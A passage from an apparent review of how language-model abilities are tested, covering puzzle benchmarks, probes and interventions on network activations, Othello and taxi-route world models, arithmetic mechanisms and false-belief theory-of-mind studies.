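People in the study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on the two-letter puzzles, so four of the five models scored higher than they did. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Whatever caused GPT-4's failures, they aren't good evidence that language models can't handle a scrambled alphabet.

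The new results don't settle who was right about GPT-4. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and a model that now counts well would succeed whichever account of GPT-4 is right. Puzzles of this type have also been public since 2023, so some of the models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4 did better with more room to reason, getting 89.3% of the one-letter puzzles right at its lowest effort setting and 99.2% at its highest.

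Several models still do worst at repairing a sequence. With two-letter steps, Qwen got 3% of these problems right, GLM 7% and Kimi 48%. The scoring requires an exact match with the intended answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may again be valid under a different rule, but someone would have to read them to find out.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A more public dispute began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, including Mirzadeh and Alizadeh of *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about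 who may be left with whom.

Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

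#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. It listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, who later explained that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Even so, two of its objections were serious.

One problem with the study was that some of its River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the study counted every failure on such puzzles against the models.

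The models also had to write out every move. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 disks need 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens. The models were limited to 64,000, so they would have failed the 15-disk puzzle however well they could reason.

That can't explain all the failures, though. The solution for 10 disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by that size. A better explanation for these middle sizes is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, will complete all 127 moves for 7 disks in 88% of attempts, but all 1,023 moves for 10 disks in only 36%. At 99% per move, its chance with 10 disks is about 1 in 30,000. A constant, fairly low error rate can therefore produce a sharp collapse in the score, so the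 collapse doesn't show that the model's method breaks down at a particular size.

The reply also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 disks. Asking for a program removes the demand for long output, but this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have produced it from memory.

#### Retests

In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles with a reasoning model of the time. They had it solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that it never needed to write a very long answer. It still had trouble at around 8 disks, so output limits were evidently not the only cause of its failures. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model solved ones with more than 100 pairs. Those puzzles are easier than they sound, because with a large enough boat the same short routine can be repeated.

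In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a much larger Tower of Hanoi, with 20 disks and more than a million moves, without an error. Each run of the model chose only one move, and the system took a vote among several runs before accepting it. The prompts contained the strategy, so the experiment did not test whether the model could have planned the solution, but it does show that careful engineering can keep errors from building up.

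The scores of zero on the biggest puzzles are therefore no evidence against a capacity to reason, and neither are the failures on puzzles that had no solution. The Apple study shows only that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure, even when they were given the procedure.

Neither objection applies to one of its results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few River Crossing puzzles of that size in training. If so, its success on the Tower of Hanoi depended largely on a familiar template. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model of late 2026 would need its own test.

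### Coloured grids, with the rules written out

Asking a model to state its rule as well as its answer can reveal where the answer alone overstates or understates its ability. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of this method in the coloured-grid experiment that Mitchell describes in her talk. The experiment used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. Team members sorted the stated rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them.

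One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by an arbitrary number, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depends on which numbers stand for the colours.

The table gives results for models that could also run code.

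| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73.0% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. With text, o3 slightly outscored people but relied on the intended ideas less often. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini did so four times as often. Anyone judging by grids alone would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on images.

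The models did poorly on images partly because they misperceived them. They often got the size of the grid wrong, and o3's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could run code, which it used to analyse the picture. Perceiving the image is an auxiliary demand if the claim is about abstract reasoning. But o3 still stated the intended rule for only 40% of the puzzles, so the competence hidden by its low accuracy was well short of what people showed.

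The human figure of 7% is uncertain because about 19% of the rules for people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended ones, the human share would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than 20 points. Nobody collected people's rules for the grids they got wrong, and nobody has tested whether people given rows of numbers would also start using the numbers.

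A model might also make up its stated rule after the fact. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing rules with grids, and found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases examined. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, though a model could still produce a grid in one way and describe another that gives the same result. The rules also varied across three runs of 48 puzzles. A model's rule stayed in the same category in only about 55% of cases, even though the overall percentages barely changed. The figures therefore describe how often a model finds the intended idea, not a fixed set of puzzles that it understands. Beger and colleagues tested no models newer than these three.

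## Examining the network's internal computation

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may be wrong, and two models that follow different rules can give the same answers on every item tested so far. Researchers who have a network's weights can instead examine its computation directly. They can record all the intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes while processing an input, then change some of them and run it again.

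The tools differ in how much they can establish. An attribution map shows which parts of the input affected an answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations, shows what information the activations contain. A causal intervention changes the activations to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map for a picture divides the model's score for an answer among the pixels and displays the result as a heat map. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues made such maps for a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network, but it recognised horses about as well as one. Its maps often highlighted the bottom left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had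 a copyright tag in that corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. The maps had suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, but the edits are much better evidence for this.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features of those parts it uses. If a horse's flank is highlighted, the model could be using its outline, its colour or the texture of the coat. Some maps are also less informative than they look. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those maps mostly highlighted edges in the picture.

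### Probes and control tasks

To test whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech, an evaluator can run sentences through the model, record the activations at each word and train a probe to predict "noun", "verb" and so on from them. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the part of speech, but the probe may have computed it rather than the model. If the activations merely identify each word, a large enough probe can learn from its training labels that "dog" is a noun.

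Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. The language model can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

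They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 nonlinear units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 nonlinear units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the control task shows that the one with 1,000 units could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change how a network's layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to tell apart there.

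When selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on something spurious, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but must keep one label throughout the task. On this view, the task looks little like language and is best solved by pure memorisation.

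A control task only measures the confound it was designed for, so other confounds need separate controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

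### Probes for truth

A probe can also read the wrong property. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding which answers a language model represents as true without giving the probe the correct answers. They recorded the model's activations for each question paired with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no". The probe turns each set of activations into a probability, and training pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1 and to stay away from 50%. A probe that tracks truth meets both conditions, because exactly one of the two answers is right.

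Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties other than truth also meet these conditions. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of each question at random. A probe could give the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 when the question ends in "banana", and do the opposite when it ends in "shed". Its two probabilities would always add up to 1 and never be near 50%, but they wouldn't indicate which answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question.

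The experiments used the 2022 model Chinchilla and two other language models of the time. The probes often detected the added word instead of the right answer. When the prompt mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, they often detected that opinion. A probe trained on the right answers could still recover them, so the models did contain the information, but the method without labels had found a more prominent feature.

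Labels don't fully solve the problem, because a probe is a trained classifier and can learn shortcuts like any other. If the true statements in its training data are also more familiar, it may learn to detect familiarity instead of truth.

#### Checking the probe against the text

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, ran into this problem when they tried to detect whether a model uses the image it is shown. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and a non-mirage if the model said without the image that it couldn't tell. They then trained probes to predict the label from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with the image present.

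The two groups of answers could easily differ in topic or wording, and a probe could use that. So the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. As a partial-input baseline for the probe, they also trained a simple classifier on the words of the answers alone. The table gives accuracy over three benchmarks combined, using linear probes on each layer's main activations.

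| Model | Training data | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Ovis | all examples | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen | pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen | all examples | 59.0% | 72.8% |

Without the pairs, the text-only classifier beat the probe for both models, so the probe's accuracy was no evidence that it had found anything beyond the wording. With the pairs, the probe had a modest lead of 7 to 9 points, though for Ovis the lead was only about one point on one benchmark, MedXpertQA. The probe's figures also come from the best of three ways of averaging the activations, which favours it a little.

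Another probe used the change in activations when the image was removed, and scored as high as 98% on one benchmark. But the labels depended on how the model responded without the image, so the score may partly reflect how the labels were defined.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording, and in the other it builds something like a false image internally. They present this as a hypothesis and call their evidence correlational. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that they tried no intervention and never showed the models a wrong image.

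### A board that researchers can edit

A network may contain information that it never uses, and only an intervention can show that it does use it. The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network was never given the board or the rules. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

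A probe with a nonlinear layer could tell from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the error rate for the same sort of probe was about 26%. Linear probes never got below 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the experimenter chose the wrong property to test for.

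To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square. They then counted the legal moves on the altered board that the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted. It averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They did the same with 1,000 positions that can't occur in a real game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions couldn't have appeared in training, so this is very good evidence that the network works out its moves from an internal board.

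Interventions can also mislead. A 2024 study by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, cited by Millière and Rathkopf, found that an edit can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. The same caution applies to interventions used to study how models answer questions about false beliefs and how they detect altered activations.

#### Many local rules

The Othello network has to compute the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined how it does both. One rule they found is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the errors.

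The network seems to work out which moves are legal in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Individual units in three of the network's layers detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned a large collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

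A commenter on the report replied that any algorithm would look like this inside such a network. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, they would lose the order that made them look like an algorithm. On this view, what matters is whether some short description generates all the rules. Another commenter pointed out that the obvious way to reconstruct the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers.

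The rules are incomplete. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because they counted only the network's first choice.

At least one game-playing network relies on more than local checks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

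### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers often say that the Othello network has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of its world and how that state changes. Li and colleagues tested for one by examining the network's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that need only a model's outputs.

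They first showed why counting legal moves isn't enough. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Differences between boards may only show up after many moves. Their compression test therefore checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether it tells apart the continuations of sequences that lead to different states.

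Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But that network passed the compression test only 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A network trained on random walks did better, but a map drawn from its routes still contained impossible streets. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

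They also tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on compression. The best of the eight models on compression, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. These scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. The Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

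#### Looking inside the taxi networks

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi networks' activations and reached a different conclusion about the network trained on wanderings. They could read the taxi's current intersection almost perfectly from that network's activations. To test whether the network used this information, they put the taxi one turn from its destination and edited the activations to match a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would be right from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection.

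| Network trained on | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Intersections where most position edits worked | Compression score | Trips completed with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.10 | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 94.0% | 0.52 | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about the first two networks and wrong about the third. The third network has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its current location on it. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become dominant. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations still identified the right intersection at the end of both routes. When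 Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

Many of the failures occurred on trips much longer than those in the training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), another study of this task, had already limited its test trips to distances like those in training, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for an inaccurate internal map.

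#### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examined what a network does with its knowledge, on the premise that someone who understands a domain can learn a related task from few examples. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well, and then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples of gravitational force. It predicted force poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

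This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned nothing general about orbits, because Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry before anyone had a theory of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks tend to treat boards alike when the boards allow the same next moves. They count this against the networks, but it may be compatible with a detailed world model. The taxi network that had a good map also represented intersections similarly when they had the same legal turns. This made its mistakes less harmful, because when it confused two intersections, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

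### How language models add

Arithmetic is a useful test case because everyone agrees on the intended rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models and two older ones, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this made the first problem's answer less likely and the second's more likely. In Llama 3 8B, the important components together accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such problems. In the middle and later layers, the model needed only about 200 units per layer, or roughly 1.5%, to get the answers right.

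Most of these units responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to such patterns. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

Partial rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule that the answer is between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that the answer ends in 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule with a slightly different range can then eliminate 168 and 178.

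Other studies of similar models have found more structure. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers as points on a helix. Position along the helix corresponds to a number's size, and position around it corresponds to repeating properties such as the last digit. The models add two numbers roughly by combining their rotations, much as one can add 5 hours to 9 o'clock by turning a clock's hand. The same year, researchers at Anthropic found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and the other computed its last digit, 5.

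These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The studies share two models, and a unit that responds to answers ending in 8 both implements a simple heuristic and reads one position on the circle. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the circular features reported in earlier work as part of a more complex mechanism. Whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on the level of detail at which it is described. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the studies covered short sums answered without written working.

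### When partial rules make up a capacity

A network that relies on a bag of heuristics may still be able to play legal Othello or add. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to treat any substantial difference from the human method as a sign that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people. They ask the reader to imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. It would be odd to deny that this model can add.

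They consider the objection that the human way should be the standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that models shouldn't have to resemble them. Requiring this would settle the matter by definition, so no experiment could change the answer.

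A mechanism described as a heuristic is a shortcut only if it fails where the intended rule would still work. Testing it on new cases can show whether it does. For example, people add long numbers by combining memorised sums of single digits with a rule for carrying. This isn't a shortcut, because it works for numbers of any length.

The answer then depends on how broad the claimed capacity is. An Othello board has a fixed size and 1,036 relevant patterns, so a collection of rules that covered them all would never fail within the game. The same rules would be useless on a larger board. A unit that recognises answers between 150 and 180 helps a model add small numbers but not seven-digit ones, so evidence that a model can add numbers below 1,000 does not show that it can add in general.

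Vafa and colleagues (2025) also prefer evaluating a model's behaviour to examining its mechanisms, partly because what researchers find inside a model may not reflect how it behaves on new data. But no one can test every new case, and internal evidence can show which ones to try. The rule about A4 predicts errors on boards where B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. In the taxi network, the position signal became much weaker once the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of training situations were like this, so an ordinary test set would almost never have included one. An evaluator who had seen the weak signal could have tested such trips deliberately.

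## False-belief tasks and theory of mind as a worked case

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

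The right answer is the basket. A child who answers with the marble's actual location will say the box, so psychologists usually take the right answer as evidence that the child can represent a belief that differs from the facts. They also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story.

This story is a conflict item for the rule "say where the object is", because the rule gives the wrong answer. But the rule "say where the object isn't" gives the right answer, and only stories in which the character's belief is true can show that a system is using it. This limitation mattered a great deal once researchers gave the task to language models.

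### Forty new stories

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's models had quickly improved at false-belief tasks. The first large GPT-3 model solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. Davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, which often describes people with differing beliefs.

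To keep the models from recalling the answers, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories. Half were like Sally's, and the other half involved a container with a misleading label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The model must complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. The story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so counting those words doesn't reveal the answer.

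A memorised template could still have worked, because all 40 characters had a false belief. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would have got a perfect score.

Kosinski fixed this in a later version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). He added three variants of each story in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag first. He also reversed all four versions by swapping the two contents or locations. Each of the resulting eight versions came with two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve one task. GPT-4's score fell to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, though those studies usually scored children less strictly. Davinci-003's score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the true-belief variants.

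Some of that last drop comes from requiring more right answers per task. A model that gets each answer right 90% of the time, independently, will solve about 66% of tasks that need four right answers but only 19% of those that need 16. So the fall from 60% to 20% doesn't by itself show that davinci-003 assumed false beliefs where there were none.

### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of two of Kosinski's original stories. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her what was inside (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%).

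Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, nobody would average the results and conclude that it is very good at multiplication. Kosinski replied that a handful of examples can't show how often a model fails, and that davinci-003 may not have understood what "transparent" means. In that case, understanding the word would be an auxiliary demand.

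Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, addressed the first objection by writing up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original belief questions right, but none when the containers were transparent. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the errors were systematic, like BERT's on HANS. An older model, davinci-002, got 66.7% right.

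Shapira and colleagues suggest that writers rarely mention unsurprising facts, so a model learns to predict surprising continuations. Training a model to be helpful may strengthen this tendency, because the model treats every detail as important, including a label the character can't read.

These models are now old, and Ullman's examples have been public since 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reported results for four reasoning models (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model) on new stories with the same kinds of alteration. The table compares the three studies on stories about moved objects.

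| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer (Ullman) | GPT-4: right answers (Shapira and colleagues) | Four reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 0% | GPT-5 got half marks, the others zero |
| The object sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | all got zero |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 97% | 83% | all got full marks |
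| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | 69% | not tested |

The reasoning models did much better on stories about labels, including those with a transparent container, so they probably understood transparency and failed the first row for some other reason. Reasoning raised Claude's total score from 7 to 10 out of 14, but Claude scored zero on the first two rows with or without it.

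In one story, a boy leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it to a suitcase while he is at school. Claude went through these events in its reasoning, called the story a "classic false belief task", and concluded that the boy would look on the chest. A memorised template would explain this well. De Haan and colleagues instead think that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The question is also a little unfair, since "where will he look?" could mean where he will look first, before he has seen the room. Each alteration had only two stories, so the scores are rough.

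### How well people do

Ullman assumed that the alterations shouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this assumption with 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as before, but people also failed half of the alterations. Both people and models were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones.

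This is a serious problem for the strictest version of the sceptical argument. Shapira and colleagues say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general, but adults wouldn't meet that standard either. This doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason, though Strachan and colleagues note that both may have stuck to a familiar script or overlooked physical facts such as transparency.

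Another test in the same study overestimated one model's ability and underestimated another's. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no for every story of this type. GPT-4 often replied that there wasn't enough information in the story to tell. When Strachan and colleagues asked which answer was more likely, it was right every time, so its earlier errors came from not committing to an answer. LLaMA2-70B, a weaker model from Meta, had outscored people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to answer that characters didn't know things, whatever the story.

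Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models without asking them questions. They gave each model 192 short passages ending in a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities it assigned to the old and new locations. In half the passages, John had seen the book move. The passages also balanced which location was mentioned first and which was mentioned last, so neither cue could reveal the answer.

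In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction when John had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and versions of OLMo 2 13B did best, at 74.5%. People got 82.7% right. Models with ten times as many parameters were about 8 percentage points more accurate.

The 34% is probably an underestimate. With only 12 underlying scenarios and a strict correction for 41 comparisons, the statistical test could easily have missed small effects. The largest models in the main sample had about 32 billion parameters, and none was newer than the OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The study provides good evidence that sensitivity to what a character knows grows with model size, but little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

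Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, because whether John had seen the move still helped to predict what people said. But both people and models attributed false beliefs more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks in", and the effect in people was within the range found in the models.

### Stories selected for difficulty

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported much lower scores, as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Its program, ExploreToM, builds stories from simple events. For example, Anne and Beth enter a kitchen, Beth salts an apple and leaves, and then she texts Charles about it. In some stories, a character watches in secret or is too distracted to notice something. After each event, the program updates what every character knows, including what they know about each other,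 so it can work out the right answers without a language model.

The program searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It tries out a few events, tests the model on the partial story, and extends the stories that cause the most errors. The 9% and 0% are each model's lowest scores across 18 sets of story types, with 90 stories in each set. On a broader random sample of questions about the stories found for them, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Because the search kept stories that the models failed, even these scores are lower than they would be on typical stories.

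The failures may also have little to do with beliefs. About half of the questions had the same answer for every character, so a model only needed to keep track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters' beliefs differed. Llama got 31% and 49%. The auxiliary demand of tracking a long series of movements seems to have caused many of the errors. Human checking agreed with the answer key on 99 of 100 questions, so mistakes in the key don't explain the failures.

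GPT-5 has since done well on a harder kind of task with similar stories. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a goal, such as making one character believe an object is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. The model had to achieve this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Some of the 600 tasks combined several goals or involved beliefs about another character's beliefs.

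GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on the false-belief goals. GPT-5's results varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, though the setting shouldn't affect the solution. Its 80% isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 9%, because Slater and colleagues didn't search for tasks that GPT-5 would fail. But the results are hard to explain by a memorised ending, because a model that knows Sally looks in the basket still has to work out whom to send out of the room, and when.

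### Swapping parts between matched stories

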